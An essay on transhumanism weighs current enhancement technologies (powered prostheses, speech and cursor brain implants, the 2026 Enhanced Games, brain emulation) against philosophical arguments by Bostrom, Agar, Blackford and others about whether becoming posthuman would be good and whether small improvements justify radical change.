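Artificial legs now come close to natural ones at some tasks. Most are passive, but powered prostheses have motors that push the wearer forward as calf muscles would. In 2024 a team led by Hugh Herr at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on seven people who had lost a leg below the knee. Surgeons had reconnected pairs of muscles in the stump so that one stretched when the other contracted, which gives the brain some sense of where the missing ankle is. Electrical signals from those muscles controlled a motorised ankle. The seven reached a top walking speed 41 per cent higher than a comparison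 group with conventional amputations, and about the same as people with two natural legs. The group was small, and the result applies only to walking. Artificial hands are generally much less capable than natural ones, which have a sense of touch and move many joints at once.

The artificial leg that has come closest to exceeding the human maximum is an unpowered carbon-fibre blade. The German long jumper Markus Rehm, who takes off from his blade, jumped 8.72 metres in 2023, farther than the winning jump at either of the last two Olympics but short of the 8.95 metres that Mike Powell jumped in 1991. Athletics officials have kept Rehm out of the Olympics because he couldn't show that the blade gives him no advantage. Even if it does help, he is still within the range of the best human jumpers. A blade that suits jumping is also awkward for standing still, and no artificial leg yet exists that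 a healthy person would sensibly swap for their own.

### Speaking through an implant

Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) describes Elon Musk's brain implant company, Neuralink, as trying to merge the human brain with technology. The company's first product, Telepathy, lets people with paralysis control computers and phones by thought. Reuters reported in January 2026 that 21 people had enrolled in Neuralink's trials worldwide, up from 12 in September 2025.

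The most thorough account of what such implants can do is *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026). It describes how one man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which English sound he is attempting, and language models then choose the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

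He communicated nearly two million words this way, at an average of 56 a minute. Before the implant he had managed six to seven words a minute, either through people trained to interpret his speech or by typing with a mouse he controlled with his head. English conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so he reached roughly a third of ordinary speed with the implant. He also kept a full-time job. But a carer had to spend about 20 minutes each day connecting him by wires through the skin to a cart of computers, which he couldn't take out of the house.

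Card and colleagues report word accuracy above 99 per cent, but the participant reached it only when reading set sentences aloud at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which tired him less, he averaged about 50 words a minute and accuracy fell to 96.5 per cent. In everyday use, he judged 53 per cent of sentences exactly right without correction, corrected another 13 per cent, and rated 26 per cent mostly correct.

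Companies have since reported results with their own devices. *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from IT之家, says that a Neuralink participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with about one word in 17 wrong. That is less than half the usual speed of conversation, although IT之家 described it in the headline as close to normal. Neuralink plans to enrol about six people in the study and has not said what the participant was doing during the measurement. In September Paradromics (2026), a company in Texas, announced that its first participant had used a fully implanted device to talk to her grandchildren by phone, choosing her own words.

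Progress since 2023 has been mainly in accuracy. Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* describes a 2023 Stanford device that was already faster than the average in Card and colleagues' home study. But devices of that generation got about one word in four wrong. The man with ALS received an implant that made far fewer errors, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*, and later software improved it further.

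Implants that let people move a cursor are closer to normal performance. Researchers score them in bits per second, a measure that combines how quickly and how accurately someone hits targets on a screen. The man in Card and colleagues' study scored 2.9. Neuralink's first user reached 8 in 2024, while the company's engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse. An implant isn't always the best tool, even for a paralysed user. With small targets, the man did far better with the implant than with a camera that tracked his eyes, but with larger ones he did better with the camera, scoring 2.6 against 1.7.

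These devices restore part of what people lose to paralysis, and for cursor control they work nearly as well as an able hand. Better software will probably not make speech implants of this type much faster than ordinary speech, because they decode a person's attempts to move her mouth and can go no faster than she attempts the words. Exceeding the speed of speech would take a device that read what someone meant before she tried to say it. A healthy person would need brain surgery to get one of today's implants, and would speak more slowly with it than she already does.

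### The Enhanced Games

Drugs are the other current way to change what a body can do. In May 2026, a company held the Enhanced Games, which let swimmers, sprinters and weightlifters take drugs that other competitions forbid, in Las Vegas. The founder, Aron D'Souza, defended this as individual freedom and promised to "redefine human limits". A commentary published by Bangor University (2026) called the event "transhumanism in practice".

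Muller (2026) reports in *Enhanced Games* that 38 of the 42 competitors had taken testosterone, other steroids or similar substances under medical supervision for eight weeks. Winners received $250,000, with a further $1 million for beating a world record. Only one athlete beat a world record across the 22 events. The table compares some of the winning results, taken from *Enhanced Games 2026* (Mata, 2026), with the standing records.

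| Event | Winner | Result | World record | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's 50 m freestyle | Kristian Gkolomeev | 20.81 s | 20.88 s | 0.3 per cent faster |
| Men's 50 m butterfly | Ben Proud | 22.32 s | 22.27 s | 0.2 per cent slower |
| Women's 50 m freestyle | Emily Barclay | 24.09 s | 23.61 s | 2.0 per cent slower |
| Men's 50 m backstroke | Hunter Armstrong, who said he took no drugs | 24.21 s | 23.55 s | 2.8 per cent slower |
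| Men's 100 m sprint | Fred Kerley, who said he took no drugs | 9.97 s | 9.58 s | 4.1 per cent slower |
| Women's 100 m sprint | Tristan Evelyn, who said she took no drugs | 11.25 s | 10.49 s | 7.2 per cent slower |
| Men's deadlift | Hafþór Júlíus Björnsson | 475 kg | 510 kg | 6.9 per cent lighter |

Gkolomeev's record is weak evidence of what drugs can do, because he wore a kind of suit that the Olympics have long banned. Swimmers in high-technology suits broke 43 world records at the 2009 world championships in Rome, where doping was banned. Gkolomeev had also swum a comparable time at a demonstration event the year before. In weightlifting, Weightlifting House's *Enhanced Games Results* (2026) reports that four of the nine athletes failed to record a valid total.

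The results of the Enhanced Games do not show that the drugs had no effect, and without a comparison group nobody can say how much they added. Most of the world's best athletes stayed away, since taking part could have ended their careers in ordinary sport, and eight weeks is a short course. Front Office Sports' *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (2026) reports that competitors set 13 personal bests, which may reflect the drugs, the suits or the prize money. Doping may also have contributed to some of the standing records.

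Available drugs didn't take anyone at the Games clearly beyond the human maximum, even with a million dollars at stake. Blackford's borderline case of radical enhancement was a sprinter who ran 100 metres in 9.2 seconds. That imaginary runner would beat Usain Bolt's record by 0.38 seconds, and Kerley missed the record by almost exactly the same margin. Drugs like these may help a good athlete approach the best, which Agar would call moderate enhancement.

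Under Sandberg's principle, nobody should stop these athletes from doping, as long as they are informed adults. The principle doesn't require the swimming and athletics federations to let them compete, because keeping someone out of a race doesn't interfere with her body. It is less clear whether the athletes were well enough informed. Health experts warned that some of the substances could shorten lives, while the company behind the Games sells many of them to the public.

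### Uploading

Uploading would leave the human body behind entirely. It rests on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does. For example, a person's belief that it is raining comes from seeing wet streets and, combined with a wish to stay dry, makes them pick up an umbrella. According to functionalists, any state with that role in a similar system is the same belief, whether neurons or silicon chips produce it. A mind needs a physical system to run on, but that system need not be biological.

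More says that most transhumanists accept some form of functionalism. He answers critics who accuse them of believing in a soul that can exist without the body by pointing out that functionalists deny a mind could exist without any physical basis. More imagines gradually replacing a person's neurons with synthetic parts. If each part sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces, she should go on talking, remembering and making jokes as before, so her mind and personality might survive even after the last neuron was gone. Stramondo's imagined patient, who has a chip that relays signals past his spinal injury, has taken a small step in this direction, and most people would call him cured.

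The philosopher John Searle objected to claims of this kind that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. Functionalists can answer that a computer simulating an adding machine really does add. The dispute is over whether feeling pain is more like raining or more like adding, and the replacement story can't settle it. A woman with a synthetic brain would insist that she still felt everything, but she would say so even if she felt nothing, because her new parts send the same signals to her mouth. The next section discusses whether she would be the same person.

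Functionalism also doesn't specify how detailed the copy has to be. If only the signals between neurons matter, engineers could ignore much of the chemistry inside each cell. If that chemistry shapes how a person learns or feels, they would have to copy it too, which would be a far larger task.

Brain emulation, which means building working computer models of brains, is at an early stage. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. The report leaves aside consciousness and the preservation of personality, although uploading a mind would be of little use to the person uploaded without both.

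The largest whole brain with a complete wiring map by then was that of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu, one of the report's five authors, had already helped turn that map into a simulation. When his team activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a real fly start to feed. But the model treats every neuron as the same simple electrical unit, and its connections never change, so it can't learn. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. In 2025 another group published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, and a human brain is more than a million times that size.

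Scientists make these maps by cutting preserved brain tissue into extremely thin slices and photographing them under electron microscopes. Anyone who wanted to upload herself this way would have to die first and trust that the copy worked. As of late 2026, nobody has uploaded a person. Sandberg's right might permit her to try, but he derives it partly from how easily others can coerce someone by controlling her body. An upload would depend on a computer in the same way, and whoever owned the computer could switch her off.

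### Contempt for the body

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller repeatedly finds "contempt for the body" in transhumanist speculation about the future of sex, and he wonders whether transhumanism as a whole rests on hatred of the human race. Blackford, who reports the charge, concedes that some of the passages Hauskeller cites do sound contemptuous of flesh and blood. But he thinks most of them express rather mild dissatisfaction, and that Hauskeller makes them sound worse by paraphrasing them uncharitably.

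More makes a similar reply, calling the body a "marvelous yet flawed piece of engineering". He finds it hard to see where critics got the idea that transhumanists loathe their bodies. Blackford's concession helps explain it, but a few scornful writers don't show how the rest of the movement feels. A person can also want to change their body because they enjoy using it, as when a hiker wants knees that never wear out.

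Uploading gives Hauskeller a better case, because it treats the body as something a person could do without. Even so, functionalism is a theory about what minds are, and someone can believe that her mind could run on a computer and still enjoy having a body. More says that transhumanists typically want to choose their bodies, including virtual ones, and to be able to move between them. A more careful critic could reply that being able to exchange bodies at will is still a loss, since people may be attached to their own bodies for reasons that have nothing to do with how well those bodies work. The man with ALS talks through a computer, in a synthetic voice that researchers matched to the one he had before he became ill. Another voice would have conveyed his words just as well. Morphological freedom would allow him to keep his own voice, but it doesn't explain why that voice should matter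 more to him than a better one.

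## Whether a posthuman life would be better, and for whom

Morphological freedom would give people a right to become posthuman, but a right to do something is not a reason to do it. Before giving his reasons, Bostrom sorts the objections to becoming posthuman into five levels:

- Level 0: nobody can do it.
- Level 1: it would cost too much, or the risks and side effects would be too great.
- Level 2: it would be bad for society, for example because humans and posthumans might come into conflict.
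- Level 3: posthuman lives would be worse than human lives.
- Level 4: posthuman lives might be better than ours, but it would still be bad for us to become posthuman or to create posthumans.

His argument addresses only levels 3 and 4. The modest results of today's stimulants, embryo scores and brain implants bear on levels 0 and 1, so they don't count against it. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not follow that anyone ought to pay for the research.

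His first thesis is that some posthuman lives would be very good, and his second is that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. Because the second thesis covers most people but not all, some might do better to stay as they are.

Bostrom uses "good" to mean good for the person who lives the life, whatever it does for others. He also uses it in the everyday sense in which we call health and money good because they usually make lives better. There are exceptions: money can get a man robbed and murdered, and a novelist who is never ill may miss the short sickness that would have turned a mediocre book into a masterpiece. To say what would usually happen to a posthuman, Bostrom has to assume a setting, and he chooses a society of posthumans that suits them about as well as ours suits us. That is a fair way to compare two kinds of life, but it leaves out the first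 people to become posthuman, who would have to live in a world designed by and for other people, as blind people do now.

### Why greater capacities might be good

Bostrom's case for posthuman lives starts with people who are already highly able in some way. In his experience, gifted musicians are at least as eager as anyone to become more musical. Money and fame may explain part of this, so he imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints but no audience. He expects the most able prisoners would still work at least as hard as the others to improve. An extra $100 means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but extra ability does not seem to lose its appeal in the same way. If every gain up to the highest level any human has reached is worth having, it would be odd if the next gain were worth nothing.

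Nobody has tested the prediction about the prisoners. Bostrom also admits that the most able may be those who always wanted the ability most, in which case their eagerness is weak evidence of what the ability is worth. The philosopher Andrés Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, adds that something can be good in itself even if more of it would not be better. Memory is good, but someone who remembered every insult she had ever received might wish for less of it.

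Bostrom also argues that there are far more possible posthuman lives than human ones, so it would be surprising if the human ones already included all the best. He compares our situation to that of a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon, and tells the tribe that so much land must hold something of great value.

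The same reasoning implies that some of the worst possible lives are posthuman too, as Bostrom would accept. The villagers have good reason to send someone to explore a large unknown territory, but less reason to move there, especially if they couldn't come back.

### Valuing what we cannot yet imagine

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom uses a theory from the philosopher David Lewis to answer anyone who objects that she can't value a life she can't picture. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, proposes that something is a value exactly when we would be inclined to value it under ideal conditions. As Bostrom states the theory, something is a value for you if you would want to want it, were you perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible.

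Vaccari repeats Agar's example of a woman who likes music but gets nothing out of Bach's Mass in B Minor. The Mass may still be among her musical values already, because she would enjoy it if she came to know it well. Bostrom thinks some posthuman experiences may be like the Mass. If so, transhumanists are saying that some human ideals are out of reach for anyone with a human body and brain, not asking people to give them up for foreign ones.

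The difficulty lies in the ideal conditions. The woman needs time and perhaps a good teacher to get to know the Mass, but she can do it with the ears and brain she has. To become perfectly acquainted with an emotion that no human can feel, she would need a different brain, which might also give her different tastes. Agar imagines posthumans with a much keener sense of smell who come to savour the scent of dog excrement. They would be perfectly acquainted with this pleasure and would value it, but Agar sees no reason why we should therefore count it among our values now, or alter our children to love the smell.

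That example relies partly on disgust. Children who gag on blue cheese often grow into adults who love it, and nobody thinks this corrupts them. But the example also raises the question of who "we" are, which Lewis lists among those his definition leaves open. If the ideal judge keeps my dispositions, she may never be able to try what the posthuman enjoys. If she acquires the posthuman's dispositions, her verdict shows what she values, which may not be what I value. Lewis thought his theory came "too close for comfort" to making different things valuable whenever people are differently disposed, though he denied that it did so. So Bostrom can consistently say that we may already value some posthuman experiences, but he has no way yet to find out which.

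### Agar's human standard

Agar builds his case on what he calls species-relativism, the view that some experiences and ways of living that members of one species are right to value may have no value for members of another. He doesn't extend this to cultures or claim that human beings are better than other creatures. Bronstein (2010), reviewing Agar's *Humanity's End*, illustrates the idea with chimpanzees. They are our close relatives, but few people take great joy in picking lice out of one another's hair or fishing for ants with a stick. Posthumans might take as little joy in our friendships and books.

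Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* contrasts two ideals of enhancement. The philosopher John Danaher explains them on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, with a pair of graphs that plot how far someone has increased a capacity against how good the increase is for her. On the objective ideal, which Agar attributes to Max More and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the line never turns down. The first 400 extra years of life may be worth more than the next 400, but the next 400 are still worth something. On the anthropocentric ideal, which uses human standards, the line can rise and then fall. An extra 100 IQ points might improve someone's life and an extra 500 might make it worse. Agar thinks enthusiasts for enhancement overlook the possibility of such a fall, though he doesn't say that every capacity has a turning point or that one graph is right and the other wrong.

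The value of a capacity can fall as the capacity grows, because capacities provide two kinds of goods. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre distinguished external goods, such as the prize money a chess player wins, from internal goods, such as the experience of planning an attack, which can be gained only by playing. A larger capacity may bring more external goods while destroying internal ones.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, stored 700,000 games and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. Agar imagines a chip that gives a human player these powers. The player could compete with the computer as an equal, but Agar thinks she would lose something of great human value, the experience of developing her talent over many years as Kasparov did. If every player had such a chip, he thinks the game would lose its point.

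Agar thinks we care little about feats far beyond human ability because we lack "veridical engagement" with them, meaning that we cannot imagine fairly accurately what it is like to do them. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014) sets out his examples. A weak chess player can read Kasparov's notes on a game and follow some of his thinking, and Kasparov was once a weak player himself, but nobody can think like Deep Blue. Fans could relate to Haile Gebrselassie when he ran the 2008 Berlin marathon in just under two hours and four minutes. Agar expects them to care less about runners with tiny robots in place of haemoglobin, who could sprint for a quarter of an hour and might need a 262-mile race to test them.

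Danaher objects that this is a psychological point. It may explain why people prefer to watch Kasparov, but people can be bored by things that would be good for them. He also finds the superhuman marathon easy to imagine, since he knows what it is like to run fast and to run for a long time. Professional chess players now study the games of programs far stronger than Deep Blue and borrow ideas from them, although they can't follow the programs' calculations.

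The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies instead that players with the chip would still have room for ingenuity unless it contained every logically possible game. Computers already let people work out far more than any eighteenth-century thinker could, and a critic at that time might have condemned them in Agar's words. The reviewer doubts that Descartes' mathematical genius would have been worth less if he had owned a computer. If our descendants became so brilliant that our hardest problems bored them, they could presumably find harder ones. Bostrom says much the same, and adds that a listener who learns to love Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs.

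I think the chess example works for games. People choose a game's rules to make it difficult for human players, so someone who finds it easy has lost the challenge that made it a game, whatever else she has gained. But few people want a better mind to win at chess. A doctor trying to find out why a patient is dying did not choose the problem for its difficulty, and would be glad if it were easier.

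According to *Should we bet on radical enhancement?* (Danaher, 2014), Agar recognises that his point about superhuman feats covers only the internal goods of human activities. He argues separately that radical enhancement isn't the only way to get the external goods. A chess player who wants the best move can already ask a program on her laptop, and perhaps a doctor can get a diagnosis in the same way. This comes close to a defence of assistive technology, since the tool has the ability and the person is unchanged. The argument doesn't work for healthspan, because a machine can't stay healthy for someone. It also doesn't help anyone who wants to understand the answer as well as have it.

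Species-relativism faces a further problem as a reason to remain human. Bostrom draws a comparison with our interest in sleep. Humans have good reason to sleep, but only because they need it, and this gives nobody a reason to refuse a change that would remove the need. If the value of our experiences depends on our being human in the same way, it ends when we stop being human, so it gives us no reason to remain human. Agar has to say that some of the things we value are different from sleep. A father's love for his daughter seems to be one of them. He wants her to do well whether or not he goes on caring about her, and he would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to her, even if he would never miss the feeling.

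Bostrom grants that people can have unconditional interests like this one, but denies that most of them would be impossible to satisfy as a posthuman. A father with a healthspan of 150 years could go on loving his daughter. In a related criticism, Blackford doubts that human beings share many specific values beyond the security of their societies, love of kin and some sympathy for others. If there are more, they may include a dislike of human limits. He suggests that Agar would have a stronger argument if he appealed to whatever values he and his readers share.

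Agar also defines being human as belonging to the biological species, a population whose members can breed with one another. He thinks radical enhancement would probably create a barrier to breeding between enhanced and unenhanced people. Blackford replies that any barrier would be mostly psychological. Ageless people might marry among themselves, as rich people in Hollywood do, without forming a separate species. The dispute matters little, because losing a father's love would be just as bad if he remained a member of *Homo sapiens*.

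### Whether an unknown can be a reason

Vaccari thinks the whole discussion rests on a word, "posthuman", that is too indeterminate to carry moral weight. "An unknown by definition cannot be a reason," he writes. He can agree to try kite-surfing without knowing what it is like because he can list his reasons: it is safe, it will probably be fun, and he enjoys flying. People who endorse a posthuman future can't list such reasons, because they are endorsing the combined result of countless separate decisions, made by people with different values over many generations. Someone with gills and someone who could see the whole electromagnetic spectrum would both have capacities outside the human range, and Vaccari finds nothing in Bostrom's picture that ranks one above the other.

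Vaccari adds that even a known capacity may do no good. He borrows the example of Cynthia, who has great empathy and could have been a kind social worker, but uses her empathy to sell non-existent property to vulnerable pensioners. He also argues that if we can't say what posthumanity would be, bioconservatives can't use its horrors as a reason against enhancement either.

Vaccari's claim about unknowns is too strong as a general principle. Not knowing what lies beyond a ridge gives villagers a reason to climb it. Vaccari is right that not knowing is a reason to investigate. Agar, whom he quotes, compares Bostrom to someone ready to buy a house without seeing it, and most people would want to look round first.

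The objection also applies unequally to Bostrom's three capacities. We know what a healthy year is like, so a person who wants fifty more of them isn't endorsing an unknown, though she can't foresee everything she will do with them. We have a rough idea of what a better memory would be like, but hardly any idea of what it would be like to feel emotions that no human has felt. Gills and infrared vision aren't on Bostrom's list. Cynthia isn't a good counterexample to his thesis about individuals either, because her empathy harms her customers but may suit her very well. Her case belongs with the level 2 objections, which concern what enhancement would do to society.

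Vaccari's objection is strongest against the ambition to remake the species. The idea that humanity should explore unknown kinds of value doesn't help parents decide whether to choose one embryo over another. Vaccari recommends judging enhancements one at a time, and quotes Bostrom and Savulescu recommending the same. This leaves the case for a longer healthspan largely intact but removes the appeal of becoming posthuman as a goal in itself.

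### Joseph Haydn and Joe Bloggs

Even if some posthuman lives would be very good, it might be bad for any of us to try to enter one. This is the level 4 objection, which Bostrom illustrates with an example. An ordinary man called Joe Bloggs may judge, by his own standards, that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than he does. It doesn't follow that becoming Haydn would be good for Bloggs. He would have to lose all his memories, goals, skills and personality, and the person who enjoyed the result might no longer be Bloggs.

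Becoming posthuman need not end the original person's existence. Bostrom argues in *Transhumanist Values* that a person can survive larger additions to her capacities than losses, such as those from brain damage. An education can transform someone's intellectual life, and a cure can give her decades she did not expect, yet nobody thinks that either ends the original person. If she keeps her most important memories, activities and feelings, gaining new capacities would not easily make her cease to exist.

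Bostrom's later essay lists conditions under which the case for a person surviving the change is strongest. She gains capacities gradually, without losing old ones, and chooses each step freely and competently. She still uses her old abilities from time to time. She keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships, and can fit the change into the story she tells about her life. Bostrom doesn't require all of these. He thinks we should not set a stricter standard for technology than for emigration, a new career or a religious conversion, which can also fail to meet some of them.

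Longer healthspan is the easiest case for a posthuman life being better. Bostrom says that if a scientist were to stop your ageing tonight while you slept, you might worry that you wouldn't wake up if the procedure failed, but not if it succeeded. The philosopher Walter Glannon disagrees about the long run, because he thinks a person survives only through links of memory and plans, and that these links could not stretch over 200 years. Agar also thinks that human memory can't sustain an identity for so long.

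Bostrom replies that he can easily think of projects that would take him centuries, and that better memory might be among the enhancements. He adds that adults don't remember being small children, and small children have no plans for thirty years ahead, so by Glannon's reasoning it would be undesirable for a child to grow up. The Notre Dame reviewer finds Agar's psychology speculative, since a treatment that extended life might also strengthen memory. Neither side has evidence about people aged 200, but Glannon's argument is weak even if he is right about memory, because a woman of 80 who will have forgotten this year by the time she is 300 still has reason to want to be 81.

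Bostrom relies more on the comparison with growing up when he turns to cognition and emotion, where it is less obvious that a person would survive becoming posthuman. An infant becomes an adult with much greater powers and a different emotional life. On a broad view of identity, the infant survives this change, and a person could survive a similarly large change into a posthuman. On a strict view, neither survives, but then failing to survive in the strict sense can be acceptable, since we don't regret that children grow up. Either way, Bostrom concludes, any objection to becoming posthuman based on identity is also an objection to growing up.

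This is a good argument about identity but a weaker one about benefit. An infant has no considered values, marriage or half-finished work, so she has much less to lose than a woman of forty. She is also growing into a kind of life that billions of people already lead, and the adults around her know roughly what it is like. Bostrom's comparisons with emigration and conversion are closer, because adults do those things and sometimes regret them.

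Bostrom accepts that what people owe to one another can count against becoming posthuman. If Mr Bloggs is so devoted to Mrs Bloggs that he would never go against her deepest wishes, and she does not want him to become posthuman, then the change may be bad for him, all things considered. Bostrom treats this as a special case, since most commitments would survive and some would be easier to keep. Such conflicts may be more common than he allows. If a man stays thirty while his wife grows old, he can keep every promise he made to her, but their marriage will still become something neither of them had in mind.

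Posthuman lives could also be good without being good for anyone now alive. Bostrom points out that we may prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile, whether or not we could join them. But he does not think this would justify replacing the present population. He says that painlessly killing everyone alive and replacing them with six billion very similar people would be a great wrong, because human beings are not disposable. So a programme that produced wonderful successors but left everyone now alive to die would miss much of what he wants.

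### The Body Snatchers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions that arguments about identity often treat as one. The metaphysical question is what makes someone the same person over time. The practical question is who she is, meaning the description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. Bostrom's conditions largely address the metaphysical worry, but Agar's worry is mostly practical.

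Agar calls a change transformative when it alters someone's mind or body in a way that warrants a significant change in how she evaluates her experiences, beliefs or achievements. He thinks radical enhancement would do this. He illustrates transformative change with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people while they sleep. In the Notre Dame reviewer's account of Agar's use of the film, the victims keep their personal memories but now have alien values, which they cannot examine critically. They can no longer love, or feel ambition, desire or faith. They believe that life is enormously better without rejection, failure and frustration, and they try to persuade everyone else to join them.

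The example does not refute Bostrom's rule about adding and subtracting, because the victims have lost the capacity for love and several others. Since none of them chose to change either, it is a clear case of what to avoid by his conditions. But the victims are delighted, which shows that a person's satisfaction after a change is poor evidence that it was good for her. If enhanced people one day report that they would never go back, we will have to ask whether the treatment improved their lives or only made them more satisfied.

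Some of Bostrom's evidence is weaker if enhancement changes what a person wants. He relies heavily on the idea that people who have a capacity are the best judges of its value, as when very old people say they want another year. The very old are good judges because they have seen more of life and mostly still want what other people want. Someone whose treatment had changed what she wanted would know the new life but might no longer be able to weigh what she had given up.

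The Notre Dame reviewer warns against the opposite mistake. He notes that the film came out when Americans thought an alien ideology had taken over the minds of Communists. He imagines that the Romans saw early Christians in much the same way, and that Southern segregationists saw civil rights campaigners that way too. All three groups saw a transformation that threatened their fundamental values, and at least the segregationists were wrong. People's alarm before a transformation is therefore no better evidence of whether it is good than their delight afterwards.

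Converts to a cause can reconsider, and many do, but the film's victims have lost the ability to criticise their own values, so nothing they learn could change their minds. A treatment that left people more contented but less able to ask whether they ought to be contented would therefore be suspect, whatever they said about it. It would deserve less trust than a treatment that made them better at asking.

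### Choosing by present values

The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied the same problem in ordinary life. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and changes the standards by which you judge it. Before having a child, for example, you don't know what it will be like, and afterwards you judge it as a parent. Paul asks whether the choice should be guided by the preferences you have now or the ones you will have afterwards.

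Blackford thinks it plausible that we have no alternative to choosing by our present desires and values. If we relied instead on whatever values we would end up with, we could justify any change that altered us thoroughly enough. He also rejects cosmic goals that bind us whether or not we care about them. The writer Ted Chu defends such a goal when he says that humanity exists to create new kinds of beings, but Blackford can't see where the obligation would come from.

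People who choose by their present values can still choose to change, because most people's present values include some openness to having different ones. Children generally want to grow up, even if they sense that adults care about other things. The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the word "aspiration" for deliberate movement towards new values. A medical student, for example, has met doctors and has some idea of what she is taking on. Blackford says that radical enhancement is at present more like what Callard would call an adventure, as when a young American sets off round Europe hoping to find herself. Nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement, so there are no mentors or manuals. The change is "doubly unknown", since it would alter the person who undergoes it and no one has yet seen how.

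Societies face a similar problem, and Blackford doesn't think it always calls for resistance. If our ancestors had foreseen which sexual taboos we would drop, they might have prevented the change, and he is glad they didn't. He worries about the scale and speed of radical enhancement, and concludes that any move towards it should go through moderate enhancement first, with pauses to take stock and decide again. Bostrom is more impatient, because people die every day that the technologies are delayed, but he too says that careful, incremental exploration may be indispensable.

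Choosing by present values favours going slowly for many people, because they have a good deal to lose and can wait for others to report back. It does not necessarily do so for everyone. A woman of 90 with a failing heart has little to lose from a risky treatment, and would miss any benefit from it if she waited twenty years for cautious results. Some healthy people value adventure more than safety. The case for caution comes mainly from our ignorance and from the harm that one person's haste might do to others.

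Small steps would reduce that ignorance. People who had lived with a treatment for ten years could tell others about it, and what began as an adventure could become something people aspire to. But small steps do less to address the problem that a person's values may change along the way. Imagine ten treatments, each of which makes a man a little cleverer and slightly less attached to his family. After each one he takes stock and sees no reason to stop. After nine he approves the tenth, though it would have horrified him at the start. Blackford's pauses would not reveal this problem if the person changing were the only judge.

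Other judges would help. If some people stopped at the third treatment and others took none, they could tell him what he no longer noticed, and he might still be able to understand them. Reversible treatments would also help, because he could then compare lives he had actually led. Even then, the original man's horror would not settle the matter, since at eight he might have been horrified to learn that he would become a tax lawyer who never climbed trees.

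Some changes can't be made in steps. An embryo can't evaluate the changes its parents choose, and the resulting child will have no earlier values to judge them by. Someone who uploaded her mind by having her brain preserved and sliced could not try part of the process first. A longer healthspan suits Blackford's method much better, because people live it one year at a time. A woman whose treatment wore off unless she renewed it could decide each year whether to continue, and could ask slightly older people how they were finding it.

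## Whether small improvements lead to fundamental change

Blackford and Bostrom recommend small steps so that people remain free to stop. Other transhumanists draw the bolder conclusion that if posthuman capacities lie further along the series of devices and medicines people already accept, it is hard to say where anyone should stop.

The sociologist James Hughes, a co-founder of the IEET and one of four writers whom Agar set out to refute in *Humanity's End*, gave the latest version of this argument in October 2026. Hughes (2026) replies in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* that Agar's argument depends on a sharp break between human beings and whatever comes next, and that there isn't one. People have already adopted fire, tools, spectacles, vaccines, cochlear implants, statins, antidepressants and the new weight-loss drugs. Each changed what a human body can do without creating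 a new species with separate interests.

### The argument from precedent

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Spectacles, vaccines and cochlear implants are morally acceptable.
2. A series of small steps leads from them to posthuman capacities.
3. No single step makes a moral difference, so if one stage is acceptable, the next is acceptable too.
4. Therefore posthuman capacities are acceptable.

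Many writers liken human enhancement to improvements we already accept. According to Sparrow's *A Not-So-New Eugenics* (2011), the philosopher John Harris thinks that anyone who welcomes what other technologies have done for us should welcome human enhancement too. In *Appendix A*, the historian Michael Bess quotes a group of scientists and ethicists who put brain chips in the same general category as education and good health habits. Bess objects that by this standard, eating a peanut butter sandwich is no different in kind from having a brain implant.

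Few people dispute the first premise. The second is a prediction, and Hughes's list supports only the early part of it, since nothing on the list has given anyone a posthuman capacity. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is false as a general rule.

Lin and Allhoff (2006), in *Nanoethics and Human Enhancement*, identify the mistake in a similar argument by the writer Ramez Naam, who says that scientists cannot draw a clear line between healing and enhancing. They compare his argument to an old puzzle about a heap of sand. No single grain's removal turns the heap into something else, but it would be absurd to conclude that a heap is the same as a bare floor. The same is true of healthspan. Going from 70 years to 150 one month at a time takes 960 steps, and no one could name the month in which the change became radical, yet living healthily for twice as long is a very large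 change.

Some steps may also matter morally in themselves. A surgeon who implants a device needs the patient to temporarily waive her right not to have her body interfered with. *The case for biotechnological exceptionalism* argues that any intervention in the body requires such a waiver, whether or not it involves technology. Moving from spectacles, which the wearer can take off, to an implant therefore requires a kind of consent that moving to better spectacles does not.

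Naam also says that people have always tried to become faster, stronger and smarter. Lin and Allhoff accept this but point out that people have always fought wars too, which doesn't justify continuing to fight them. They offer transhumanists a better argument. Nobody chose their genes or upbringing, so nobody should have to live with the result. On this argument, a person who may bring herself up to the level of others may also go "a little—or a lot—beyond". The first half is persuasive. But "or a lot" follows only if whatever justifies a small change also justifies a large one, and assuming that repeats the heap mistake.

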